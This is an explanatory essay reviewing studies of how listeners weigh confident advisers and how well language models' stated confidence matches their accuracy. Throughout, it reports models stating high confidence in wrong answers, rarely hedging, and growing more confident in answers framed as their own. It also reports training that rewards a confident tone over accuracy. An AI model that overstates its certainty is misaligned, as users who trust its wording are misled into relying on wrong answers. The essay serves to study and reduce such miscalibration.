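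*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) makes the structure clearer by using log-odds (the logarithms of the odds), which turn multiplication into addition. If several experts start from a common prior, each expert's opinion is that prior plus a term for the strength of her own evidence. A hearer who shares the prior should add the evidence terms but count the prior only once. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) likewise says that, for opinions about objective chances, Upco in effect adds another person's evidence to one's own. Easwaran and colleagues offer Upco only as a heuristic, and they modify it for people who share background knowledge. So in practice the man needs to know where his 20% came from before he can combine it with anything.

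### The preference for confident advisers

People rarely have a record of how accurate a source has been at each level of confidence, so psychologists have studied how they judge sources without one. In three experiments reported in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004), college students evaluated two fictional financial advisers who estimated how likely each of several stocks was to rise. One adviser gave moderate estimates and was reasonably well calibrated, while the other gave more extreme estimates and was overconfident. The students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser in all three experiments. They also tended to think he knew more, and in the third experiment his confidence affected how many correct predictions they thought he had made.

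Price and Stone attribute this to a confidence heuristic, an assumption that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. The students' impression of the extreme adviser's predictions was wrong. According to *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013), both advisers predicted the same direction for every stock and were right on 18 of 24. The extreme adviser stated his predictions with 15 percentage points more confidence, saying 80%, for instance, where the moderate one said 65%.

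The extreme adviser does look better if we judge each prediction separately. Suppose, for simplicity, that the moderate adviser always says 75% and the extreme one always says 90%. On the 18 stocks they get right, 90% is closer to the outcome, so the extreme adviser is ahead three times in four. On the six they get wrong, however, his error is larger. If we score each prediction by the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), the extreme adviser averages 0.21 and the moderate one about 0.19, where lower is better. A student would have to keep a running total to notice that the moderate adviser does better overall.

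The preference also mattered less than it appears to, because the extreme adviser would harm only people who took his figures at face value. His extra 15 points worsened his calibration but not his discrimination, so a student who subtracted them could have used either adviser equally well.

*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) reports that reflective thinkers regard moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except where the situation allows high certainty. Price and Stone's third experiment, however, suggested that people who enjoy thinking more (those with a greater "need for cognition") had a stronger preference for the extreme adviser. Enjoying thought and being reflective are different traits, so both results may be right, but together they give little reason to expect thoughtful people to avoid the heuristic.

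### What a confident mistake costs

In the two experiments of *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues found that an error damaged a witness's overall credibility more if he had been confident about the point he got wrong. After an error, a less confident witness could seem more credible than a more confident one.

MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008), in *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)*, asked participants to choose between two opposing witnesses to a car accident. Neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom they found credible. The researchers conclude that people presume a speaker's confidence is a valid sign of accuracy until they get evidence about her calibration, and then judge her by that evidence. This calibration hypothesis predicts the same response to a stranger as the confidence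 heuristic does, but the opposite response to a speaker whom the listener has caught in a confident mistake.

Sah and colleagues tried to explain why these experiments and Price and Stone's had different results. In their first study, 184 people, mostly students, estimated the weights of ten strangers from photographs of their heads and shoulders. They assigned probabilities to 14 ten-pound ranges, received advice from someone who had supposedly seen a full-length picture, and could then revise their estimates. More accurate estimates gave them a better chance of winning $100. Each participant had one of four fictional advisers, who was either confident (95% on average) or hesitant (30%), and either right or wrong about all of the first five photographs. Participants learned the true weight after each of these. For the last five photographs, they received correct advice without a stated confidence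 and were not told the true weights.

Among the accurate advisers, participants rated the confident one more credible than the hesitant one (4.00 against 3.67). Among the inaccurate advisers, they rated the confident one less credible (2.23 against 2.84). These ratings support the calibration hypothesis. But Sah and colleagues also measured influence, by how far participants moved from their first estimate toward the advice, as a fraction of the distance between the two. Accurate advisers had more influence than inaccurate ones (0.84 against 0.54), but advisers' confidence made no significant difference. Although participants rated the confidently wrong adviser less credible than the hesitantly wrong one, there was no clear sign that they followed him less.

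The second study, with 377 people and five photographs, varied the feedback. When feedback was free, the results were much as before. Without feedback, participants rated the confident adviser as more credible (3.54 against 3.20) and moved 0.93 of the way to his advice, compared with 0.60 for the hesitant one. Whether the advice was right made no difference, since participants could not tell.

In the third condition, participants could pay one lottery ticket before each photograph for feedback on the adviser's accuracy. They could earn at most two tickets per photograph, and they bought feedback only about 22% of the time. The confident adviser again had more influence than the hesitant one (0.77 against 0.54). Of the participants with a confident adviser, 35% bought feedback at least once, compared with 53% of those with a hesitant one. The gap in influence was wider among participants who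 never bought feedback (0.83 against 0.42), but they may differ from the rest in other ways.

At that price, declining to buy feedback could be sensible. Checking the confident adviser less is harder to defend, because someone who intends to adopt nearly all of an adviser's estimate has more to lose if the adviser is no good. Being 95% sure means an adviser is probably good only if his confidence is well calibrated, and the feedback would have tested that.

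Sah and colleagues suggest that Price and Stone's students failed to notice the extreme adviser's overconfidence because it was only 15 points, and because the students had no real money at stake and did not have to make their own predictions. If so, listeners punish overconfidence when it is gross and easy to see, and may even reward a moderate amount.

### Confidence that outruns the evidence

Listeners consider more than accuracy when they find out whether a speaker was right. *Speaker trustworthiness* (2023) describes two online experiments on witnesses to a car accident, one confident about everything and the other unsure who the passenger was. The 108 participants in the first experiment rated each witness's credibility from 1 to 6, and did so again each time they learned something new. The confident witness averaged 4.38 at the start. When participants learned that both witnesses had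 named the wrong passenger, his average fell to 2.67, well below the hesitant witness's 4.10. It recovered to 4.07 when they learned that the passenger had an identical twin who was also a friend of the driver.

In the second experiment, with 109 participants, both witnesses named the right passenger, and the confident witness's rating rose from 4.42 to 4.79. Camera footage then showed that the passenger had been facing away from the witnesses the whole time. The confident witness's rating fell to 3.43, below the hesitant witness's 3.94, even though he had named the right passenger. The footage barely changed the hesitant witness's rating.

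These judgments make sense as predictions of how accurate someone will be next time. A single success is weak evidence about a speaker, and weaker still if she had no way of knowing the answer. An honest mistake about twins is little evidence of how she would do when there is no twin. The participants were judging imaginary people and had nothing to gain by judging well, so the results show what they thought of the witnesses rather than whose word they would act on. Someone who gets a confident answer from a chatbot will find it harder to make such judgments, because there is rarely anything like camera footage to show whether the answer had a good basis or was lucky. The nearest equivalent is a link to a document that supports the answer.

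### Whether listeners correct an adviser's figures

The rule for using stated confidence requires the listener to adjust each figure, not just to think less of overconfident people. As Stanciu and Fiser point out, Sah and colleagues could not test this because each of their advisers was always right or always wrong, so participants gained nothing by following changes in an adviser's confidence.

Stanciu and Fiser designed an experiment in which participants would benefit from the adjustment. Sixty people watched two fictional advisers guess, 120 times, which of two pictures showed a particular kind of alien. The advisers marked their confidence on a scale, and the screen then showed the correct answer. Participants also saw running summaries of each adviser's accuracy and average confidence. They then placed 60 bets without seeing the pictures, using only the advisers' answers, which disagreed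 every time.

In the key comparisons, both advisers were equally accurate, but one was well calibrated and the other was about 15 points overconfident or underconfident. A participant who corrected for this would have followed an underconfident adviser even when he was up to 15 points less confident than the other. Instead, participants shifted about 4 points the wrong way, towards the calibrated adviser. When the other adviser was overconfident, they showed no overall shift, though individuals varied widely. They had understood the task, because when the advisers stated equal confidence but differed in accuracy, they shifted about 13 points towards the more accurate one, close to the ideal 15.

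Participants also reported their confidence in each bet. Nearly all followed the confidence of the adviser they had chosen and ignored the other adviser's. This is a large mistake. If one adviser is 80% sure of the left-hand picture and an equally well-informed and independent one is 70% sure of the right-hand picture, the odds on the left are 0.8/0.2 × 0.3/0.7, so a bettor should be only about 63% sure of it. Stanciu and Fiser warn that such errors could amplify overconfidence as information passes from person to person.

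The sample is small, and participants may not have read the unnumbered scale as the researchers intended. Still, a constant error of 15 points is about the easiest kind to correct, and participants had more feedback about their advisers than people normally get. They seem to have learned who was more accurate without learning what each adviser's confidence was worth as evidence.

### Why following confidence usually works

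Confidence is usually related to knowledge. If it weren't, people who follow it without checking would do badly. Thomas and McFadyen introduced the term "confidence heuristic" in a theoretical paper in 1995. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) explain in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* that the heuristic applies when people have different information but a common interest in reaching the right decision, and when they express confidence in proportion to what they know. A used-car dealer may know far more about a car than his customer does, but she has no reason to be swayed when he sounds sure, because their interests differ.

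Pulford and colleagues tested the confidence heuristic on pairs of people. In their first experiment, 56 students tried to match a police-style composite picture to one of nine photographs. One member of each pair usually had a good likeness and the other a poor one, and neither could see the other's picture. Each got 40p if both chose the right face, 20p if they agreed on a wrong one, and nothing if they disagreed. The partner with the good likeness was more confident and prevailed on 61% of trials, compared with 32% for the partner with the poor one. In a second experiment, 82 people compared the sizes of simple shapes, which gave them less to discuss, and the figures were 86% and 8%.

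A third experiment compared face-to-face conversation with instant messaging and found no significant difference, so people could evidently convey their confidence without seeing or hearing each other. One cue was who proposed an answer first. The partner with strong evidence proposed first on 73% of trials, and in both conditions, the more often people proposed first, the more often they prevailed.

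These experiments show that better-informed people tend to be more confident and to get their way. It is less clear whether their confidence persuaded their partners, because the researchers varied people's evidence, not their confidence, and people could also give reasons. The payments encouraged people to agree even when they had doubts. But the partners with weak evidence were right to give way, and they could do so without seeing the other person's picture.

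Outside the laboratory, interests often diverge, and reputation can do some of the work of a common interest. *Speaker trustworthiness* describes confidence as a commitment: a confident speaker is more likely to be believed, but loses more if she is wrong. A small calculation shows how this makes her confidence informative. Suppose that sounding sure instead of hedging gains her *g*, that a confident error costs her *L* if someone discovers it, and that the chance of discovery is *d*. If her chance of being right is *a*, sounding sure pays only when the gain exceeds the expected loss:

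$$g > (1-a)\,d\,L, \quad\text{that is,}\quad a > 1-\frac{g}{dL}$$

Suppose a speaker benefits from sounding sure, but being caught in an error would harm her ten times as much. If errors are always discovered, she should sound sure only when she is more than 90% likely to be right. A hearer who knows roughly what is at stake for her can then infer from her confidence that she is probably right, even without a record of her past answers. If the chance of discovery falls to one in five, the threshold drops to 50%. At one in ten it reaches zero, so she benefits from sounding sure about everything, and her confidence gives the hearer no evidence that she is right.

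Listeners depend on one another to check whether speakers' confidence is justified, so a person who trusts a confident speaker without checking is relying on other people to catch the speaker's errors. Sah and colleagues' participants checked least on the advisers who sounded most sure.

### Which of these conditions a chatbot meets

A speaker can match her confidence to her knowledge only if she has some sense of how likely she is to be right. Whether a language model has a similar sense is an empirical question. Even if it does, that sense has to affect how the model words its answers. Pulford and colleagues suggest that people may express confidence in proportion to their knowledge because of social norms, habit or even instinct. A chatbot's wording depends on the text it learned from and on what its developers rewarded afterwards.

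If developers reward answers that human raters like, they could make a model sound surer without making it more accurate. In the experiments on human advisers, participants without feedback were more impressed by confident advisers, whether or not the confidence was justified, and raters who do not check an answer are in the same position. Rewards based on checked answers could instead bring the model's stated confidence closer to its accuracy. If developers penalise a model by the squared gap between its stated confidence and the outcome, its average penalty is lowest when it states its true chance of being right. The penalty can shape the model's output even if the model does not mind it in the way a human speaker minds losing her reputation.

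The company behind a chatbot may lose customers over the chatbot's errors, so its position differs somewhat from the used-car dealer's. But users never notice many of those errors, so the chance of discovery in the calculation above is low. The company would then gain from a confident tone more often than it lost by one, unless testers or regulators caught the errors that users missed.

Smaller cues, such as who answers first, also lose their value when the source is a chatbot. In the pairs that Pulford and colleagues studied, proposing an answer first was a fair sign of strong evidence, because people with weak evidence tended to hold back. A chatbot normally answers as soon as anyone asks. Experiments with AI advisers can show whether users follow a chatbot's confidence anyway, but the reasons that make it sensible to follow a colleague's confidence mostly don't apply to a chatbot.

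The man therefore shouldn't give the chatbot's 90% the benefit of the doubt that he might give a pharmacist's. But it is much easier to measure how accurate a chatbot is when it states 90% confidence than to do the same for a person. If a customer remembers ten times when a pharmacist was 90% sure, and she was right seven times, the margin of error on that 70% is nearly 30 points either way. A tester can reduce the margin to about 3 points by using a thousand questions on which a chatbot states 90%, though the result applies only to that version of the model and to similar questions.

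## How well language models' stated confidence matches their accuracy

Several groups have tested how often recent models are right at each level of stated confidence. Most of the models were overconfident, but the degree of overconfidence depends on the model, the difficulty of the questions and what the tester counts as confidence.

### Word probabilities, stated numbers and tone

Researchers often use "confidence" to mean the probability that a language model assigns to the next word. Chatbot users normally don't see these probabilities. On a multiple-choice question, researchers read off the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescale them to add up to one. In a variant called P(True), they show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is correct, and read off the probability of the word "true".

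Users can ask a chatbot to state its confidence as a number. The model generates this number as text, so its training shapes it. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary chat models gave a multiple of 5% about 91% of the time, much as people do.

Most users never ask a model how confident it is, so they can judge only from the tone of its answer. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) measured tone by paying online workers to rate the confidence of hedged sentences from 0 to 100, then training a small program to predict the ratings. The program's score reflects an average over readers who disagree. Tao and colleagues say that 30% and 70% are both reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple".

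These measures can disagree because a word's probability is not the probability that the answer is right. If a model has just written "therefore the answer should be C", the letter C is almost certain to come next, however bad the reasoning was. A model may also have information about its own accuracy that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' internal activity contains a well-calibrated signal of whether an answer is right, but that this signal is almost unrelated to the one behind the stated number. Their cosine similarity was below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no overlap.

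*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several other models of that period stated more than 80% confidence in their answers to medical exam questions whether they were right or wrong. Their word probabilities were high more often for right answers than for wrong ones. Michael and colleagues later found that stated confidence was slightly better calibrated than word probabilities in GPT-4o and two Llama models. Both results can be true because the medical test measured discrimination (whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones), while the later test measured calibration (whether confidence matches the share of answers that are right). The later test also had the models reason before answering, which inflates word probabilities.

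A model's tone and its stated confidence numbers can also differ in how well they track accuracy. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Tao and colleagues measured how well each separated right answers from wrong ones. They used AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance. GPT-5's numbers scored 0.72, but its hedges scored only 0.53, even when prompted to hedge if unsure. Claude Sonnet 4 showed the reverse, with 0.49 for its numbers and 0.82 for its hedges. A user would need test results for the particular model to know which to rely on.

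### Harder questions, more overconfidence

Michael and colleagues gave six sets of questions to 11 models released in 2024 and 2025. The models' average stated confidence was 88%, and their average accuracy was 79%. The gap varied widely between sets. GPT-4o was slightly underconfident on a set of science questions, with 92% confidence and 97% accuracy. On logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, its confidence was 86% and its accuracy was 36%.

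Psychologists have known about this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. It arises whenever confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. A source that always states 80% confidence will be overconfident on questions it gets right 60% of the time and underconfident on those it gets right 95% of the time.

Logic puzzles differ from science questions in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built the LifeEval test, in which only the difficulty changes. The model receives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables supply the real probability. The models' stated confidence averaged 34% for the one-year range, where the real probability was under 10%, and 81% for the 20-year range, where it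 was 92%.

The researchers also measured how fast overconfidence grew as the questions got harder. A slope of 1 means, roughly, that a model's confidence does not change with difficulty. Claude Haiku 3, from 2024, had a slope of 0.996, and the chat models averaged 0.73. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, averaged 0.17. Their expected calibration error was 0.04, compared with 0.15 for the chat models.

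Some of the reasoning models may have memorised the life tables. An automated judge found strong evidence of this in 71% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses. But it found almost none in the responses of Claude Sonnet 3.7, which still had a slope of 0.18, so memorisation can't be the whole explanation. Reasoning models did fail on other tasks. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was 81% sure of its answers to the logic puzzles but got 42% of them right.

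Because of the hard-easy effect, the man with the painkiller should discount a stated 90% more heavily if his question is hard.

### Answers presented as the model's own

In one of the six question sets, the researchers supplied the answers, about half of them false, and told each model that the answers were its own. Claude Sonnet 4 was 96% sure of these answers on average, though only 52% were right. Being told that it had written the answers may have contributed to its overconfidence.

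In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested whether models are more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own. They placed each of the four options of multiple-choice questions in either the model's part of the conversation or the user's, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. Across six open-weight models, confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, by 16 percentage points on P(True), 18 on stated percentages and 27 on a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". GPT-5.2 showed gaps of 8, 11 and 22 points on the same measures.

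Since exactly one of the four options is correct, a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the total was between 135% and 243% for answers framed as the user's and between 198% and 315% for answers framed as the model's own. Three in four of these answers were wrong by design, so any rise in confidence would look like worse calibration. But the gap between the two framings also appeared on arithmetic problems and on questions without listed options, where it averaged between 8 and 20 points.

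This result is the opposite of what chatbots' known tendency to agree with their users would suggest. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as a sign that it had grounds for it. But models also give answers without good grounds, and the extra confidence made their calibration worse. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) similarly reports that asking a model how confident it is about a question before asking for the answer significantly reduced its overconfidence.

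This effect may also help to explain a result from Carnegie Mellon University. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared people with free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude over two years, so much of the data is now out of date. In one study, participants tried to identify 20 sketches. Bittel, in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, reports that Gemini predicted it would get about 10 right and got fewer than one on average. Afterwards, it estimated its score at 14.4. People also overestimated their scores, but they lowered their estimates after doing badly, while the models generally did not.

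The models weren't overconfident at everything. During the 2023–24 American football season, ChatGPT-3.5 predicted 66.4% of the winners correctly and estimated that it would get 67.1%, which made it better calibrated than the study's 502 human participants. But it gave that estimate before the games, so the result doesn't show that it could have recognised afterwards that it had done badly.

### Hedging and declining to answer

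Models seldom hedge unless asked. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75% of wrong answers carried no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% versus 40%), but a reader judging by tone alone would have separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance (AUROC 0.56).

Some of the questions in that study left out information needed to answer them. A model that answers such a question has to guess what the user meant, and 52% of these answers were wrong. Only 27 of the 471 answers stated the guess or mentioned that information was missing. For example, a user who asks whether "my tablets" are safe with a painkiller, without naming the tablets, could get a firm answer about a different drug.

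How a model expresses confidence also depends on who it is meant to be addressing. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) asked six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions in different roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a citizen addressing a monarch. The models almost always expressed some uncertainty under strict hierarchies, while in a neutral setting most expressed it only in words, only in numbers, or in neither. How well their confidence matched their accuracy changed drastically between roles.

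A model can also decline to answer. Ulmer and colleagues cite a March 2025 test in which the Columbia Journalism Review asked chatbots to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its responses and never declined. Michael and colleagues discarded only 54 of roughly 80,000 responses because the model said something like "maybe" or "I'm not sure", but they had instructed the models to answer.

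Some newer models may decline more often. Tao and colleagues counted a refusal on SimpleQA as zero confidence, so a model scores well if it declines the questions it would have got wrong. Without any instruction to hedge, the small model GPT-5-mini had an AUROC of 0.76, while the full GPT-5 had 0.50. Refusals probably explain part of GPT-5-mini's lead, though the scores don't separate refusals from hedges. Refusing more often is not always better, because a model may also decline many questions it would have answered correctly.

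### Training on what people prefer

One proposed cause of overconfidence is training that rewards the answers human raters like. Raters compare pairs of answers, and developers train a separate reward model to predict which answer a rater would prefer. They then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters prefer answers that sound confident, the chatbot can learn to sound confident.

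Studies of reward models support this account. Leng and colleagues, cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, found that these models often favour confident responses whether or not they are correct. In a 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues, cited by Ulmer and colleagues, reward models gave hedged statements negative scores. The same models scored plain statements above ones with words like "certainly", so the bias seems to be more against doubt than in favour of emphatic confidence. That fits *Wrong with Confidence*, where only 2% of wrong answers were openly assertive.

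Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also compared each of their six models before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into a chatbot. Accuracy rose by about 5 points, but the expected calibration error of the word probabilities also rose, from an average of 0.06 to 0.22 when the researchers used the finished models in chat format. This is good evidence that the later training worsens calibration, but that training has several parts, and the comparison can't show whether the part based on human preferences is the cause.

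Overconfidence may also come from the example conversations that developers usually train a model on before any rater is involved. Ulmer and colleagues found that three of four such collections contained more expressions of certainty than of doubt. In a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues, stated numbers were better calibrated after training on preferences, although word probabilities were worse calibrated. The improvement in stated numbers is sometimes taken as evidence against the preference account, but it did not appear in any of the six newer models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, whose stated percentages were also worse calibrated after the later training.

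### Scoring that rewards a guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame the tests developers use to judge their models. Their argument begins with pre-training. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model that has rarely seen a person's birthday can't tell the true date from a plausible false one. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a model makes false statements at least about twice as often as it would misjudge whether a statement is valid. As a special case, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

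Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in such cases. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this:

1. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know".
2. A model with a chance *p* of being right therefore expects *p* points from guessing and none from abstaining.
3. So guessing is the better policy however small *p* is.
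4. Developers who optimise their models for these tests will end up with models that guess.

A penalty for wrong answers would change the second step. If an error costs *c* points, guessing pays only when

$$p > c\,(1-p), \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a test gives one point for a right answer, takes away three for a wrong one and gives none for abstaining, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues want the best-known tests to stop penalising abstention, because a few hallucination tests can't outweigh all the others.

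The first step is well supported by *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), which lists eight widely cited tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty. To illustrate the behaviour they want to explain, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

The fourth step has less evidence to support it. The tests reward guessing, which gives developers an incentive to train models that guess, but this doesn't show that the incentive caused the guesses. Better evidence would come from training the same model twice, with and without a penalty for errors, and comparing how often each version declined to answer.

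The argument also explains less about tone than it may seem to. A test of this kind gives "30 September" and "I think it's 30 September" the same mark, so it gives a model no reason to leave out the "I think". It does discourage "sometime in autumn", which would earn nothing. Developers commonly train reasoning models in a similar way, by rewarding right answers, yet the reasoning models in Michael and colleagues' study stated better-calibrated confidence numbers than the other models. Models probably guess because of how they are scored, and their guesses probably sound like knowledge because of training on preferences and example conversations.

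### The newest models

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 multiple-choice questions in July 2026. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Two models did better than the human tester, though one person is a weak basis for comparison. Several others did worse than they would have by guessing at random and stating a confidence equal to chance. Larger models and longer reasoning generally helped, but newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

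Some remedies work on existing models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues brought calibration close to that of the raw text predictors by presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking how likely it was to be right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* describes a method that reads the internal accuracy signal and steers the model's stated confidence towards it. This lowered calibration error in every model tested. Tao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to hedge when its repeated answers to a question disagreed. The AUROC of its hedges rose from 0.50 to 0.73 on one set of questions, but reached only 0.58 on SimpleQA.

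Two of the latest models differ considerably in calibration. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a September audit of AI agents that answer questions, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on average but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the easier condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. GPT-5.6 Sol also stated at least 90% confidence in nearly all its answers, which gives users little help in telling which ones are wrong. Fable 5's stated confidence varied more.

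## Whether users take confident wording as a sign that the model is right

An overconfident model need not mislead users, because they could discount its confidence. Michael and colleagues found that recent models are too sure of their answers on average, so the harm depends partly on whether users are also too sure of those answers. Some researchers ask people how likely a model's answer is to be right, and others record whether people accept it. These measures can differ, since the man with the painkiller might think the chatbot's answer only 70% likely to be right and still take the tablet because his back hurts.

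### Users' estimates of a model's accuracy

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared users' estimates of a model's accuracy with the model's internal confidence, which users never see. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions ranging from high-school to professional level, and their internal confidence was the probability each assigned to the letter it chose. A small version of GPT-4o answered short trivia questions, and its internal confidence was P(True), the probability it assigned to its own answer being true. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with one model's answers and ordinary explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

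With all three models, users' estimates of whether answers were right were worse than the models' internal confidence. The models' expected calibration error was between 0.10 and 0.15, while the users' was 0.26 with GPT-3.5, 0.29 with PaLM 2 and 0.17 with GPT-4o. On the multiple-choice questions, the users' error came mostly from overestimating how accurate the answers were. Users were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an AUROC of about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better on it.

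The choice of questions may explain some of the users' overconfidence in the models. The researchers wanted to cover the full range of the models' internal confidence, so they included more hard questions than a random sample would. GPT-4o got 85% of a larger trivia sample right but only 63% of the questions that users saw, so a user who expected its normal performance would have looked overconfident. This can't explain the result for PaLM 2, which scored about the same on both sets (51% and 50%), yet users overrated its answers the most. It also can't explain why users were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, since a person who expects too much of a model overall can still notice which of its answers are better.

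### Longer explanations and matched wording

In a second experiment, with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write nine versions of each answer, combining three levels of stated confidence ("sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure") with a long explanation, a short one or none. The long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the versions without an explanation had about nine words.

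Users were less confident in an answer when the model hedged and more confident when the explanation was longer. Longer explanations did not help them spot errors. The AUROC of their estimates was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation, which is not a reliable difference. In people, length is some evidence of knowledge, as is an expert style, but a model can write a long explanation whether or not it has the facts right.

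The researchers then estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched its internal confidence. They reused the existing data, keeping only the responses whose wording happened to fit a rule. For GPT-3.5, the rule was "not sure" when internal confidence was at most 65%, "somewhat sure" up to 75%, and "sure" above that. In the remaining responses, users' calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.15 and their AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.69. Across the three models, matched wording closed between a third and two-thirds of the gap between users and models in discrimination.

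These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the improvement for GPT-3.5 was a little over half as large. Asking a model to sound unsure also sometimes changed its reasoning. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 for a short, unsure explanation of a correct physics answer, it gave a bad argument against the answer and then chose another option. In a follow-up with 81 people, the models reworded their ordinary explanations instead, and users' estimates again improved.

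Better estimates did not lead to better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answer after reading the model's. They chose the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A hedge could give them a good reason to doubt the model's answer, but they didn't know the subject well enough to pick the correct one from the other three options. The man with the painkiller is better placed because he can ask a pharmacist when the model hedges.

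### Accepting and rejecting advice

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, studied how people use advice when they already have their own answer. Their 184 participants tried 20 logic puzzles, each with five options. After answering a puzzle alone, they saw advice that they believed came from an AI system, given with high, moderate or low confidence, and could change their answer. The researchers had scripted the advice, which was right on ten puzzles. Confidence was high for right advice or low for wrong advice on eight puzzles, reversed on seven, and moderate on five.

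Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after the advice when the AI's expressed confidence matched its accuracy, but by only 2 points when its confidence was high for wrong answers and low for right ones. Both overconfidence and underconfidence contributed to the difference. Fregosi and colleagues measured the effect of overconfidence on puzzles that participants had first got right and the AI got wrong. The odds of switching to a wrong answer were 0.46 when the AI was highly confident and 0.14 when it was only slightly confident. If these are simple odds, participants switched about 32% and 12% of the time, respectively.

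Underconfidence had a larger effect. When participants were wrong at first and the AI was right, their odds of still ending up wrong were about 0.5 if the AI expressed high confidence and about 6 if it expressed only slight confidence. On the same reading, they accepted the correction about 65% of the time in the first case and about 14% of the time in the second.

Every participant in this experiment saw a mixture of puzzles in which the expressed confidence was wrong almost as often as it was right. The 20 points and the 2 points therefore describe two groups of puzzles, not a well-calibrated system and a badly calibrated one. People who follow confidence will do better on puzzles where it points the right way. The two groups also contained different puzzles, and everyone saw them in the same order, so some of the gap may come from the puzzles themselves. The experiment still shows how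 strongly people followed the labels, even though nobody had told them the labels were reliable.

Participants also rated how useful the advice was, from 1 to 4. Highly confident advice averaged 2.48 and slightly confident advice 1.87. Whether the confidence was accurate made much less difference (2.21 against 2.09). Training a model on such ratings would therefore reward a confident tone more than accurate confidence.

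### Hedges in ordinary language

Most chatbots don't label their answers with a confidence level, so any doubt has to come through in the wording. In an early experiment on hedging, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI system. The others saw answers taken from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023, half of which were wrong, and could follow links or search the web. One of these groups saw only unhedged answers. For two others, the researchers added a hedge to a random half of the answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

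Without hedges, participants agreed with the AI 81% of the time and answered 64% of questions correctly. With first-person hedges, they agreed 75% of the time and got 73% right, and with impersonal hedges, they agreed 78% of the time and got 68% right. Only the first-person group differed significantly from the group without hedges. People with no AI system did best, at 74%, unsurprisingly, since half of the AI's answers were wrong. Citing this experiment, Microsoft recommends first-person hedges in its design guidance, but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire.

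The evidence that first-person hedges work better than impersonal ones is weaker than these results suggest. When Kim and colleagues compared the two groups directly, the only significant difference was that people who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system again. Agreement fell more in the group that saw impersonal hedges, from 85% on unhedged answers to 71% on hedged ones, than in the first-person group, where it fell from 80% to 73%.

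First-person hedges may instead have made people warier of the system as a whole. In an exploratory analysis, the group shown these hedges got 44% of the questions right when the AI was wrong but did not hedge, compared with 33% in the other two groups that saw AI answers. If the hedges did make people warier, they acted as a general warning, like a notice that a chatbot can make mistakes, as well as information about particular answers.

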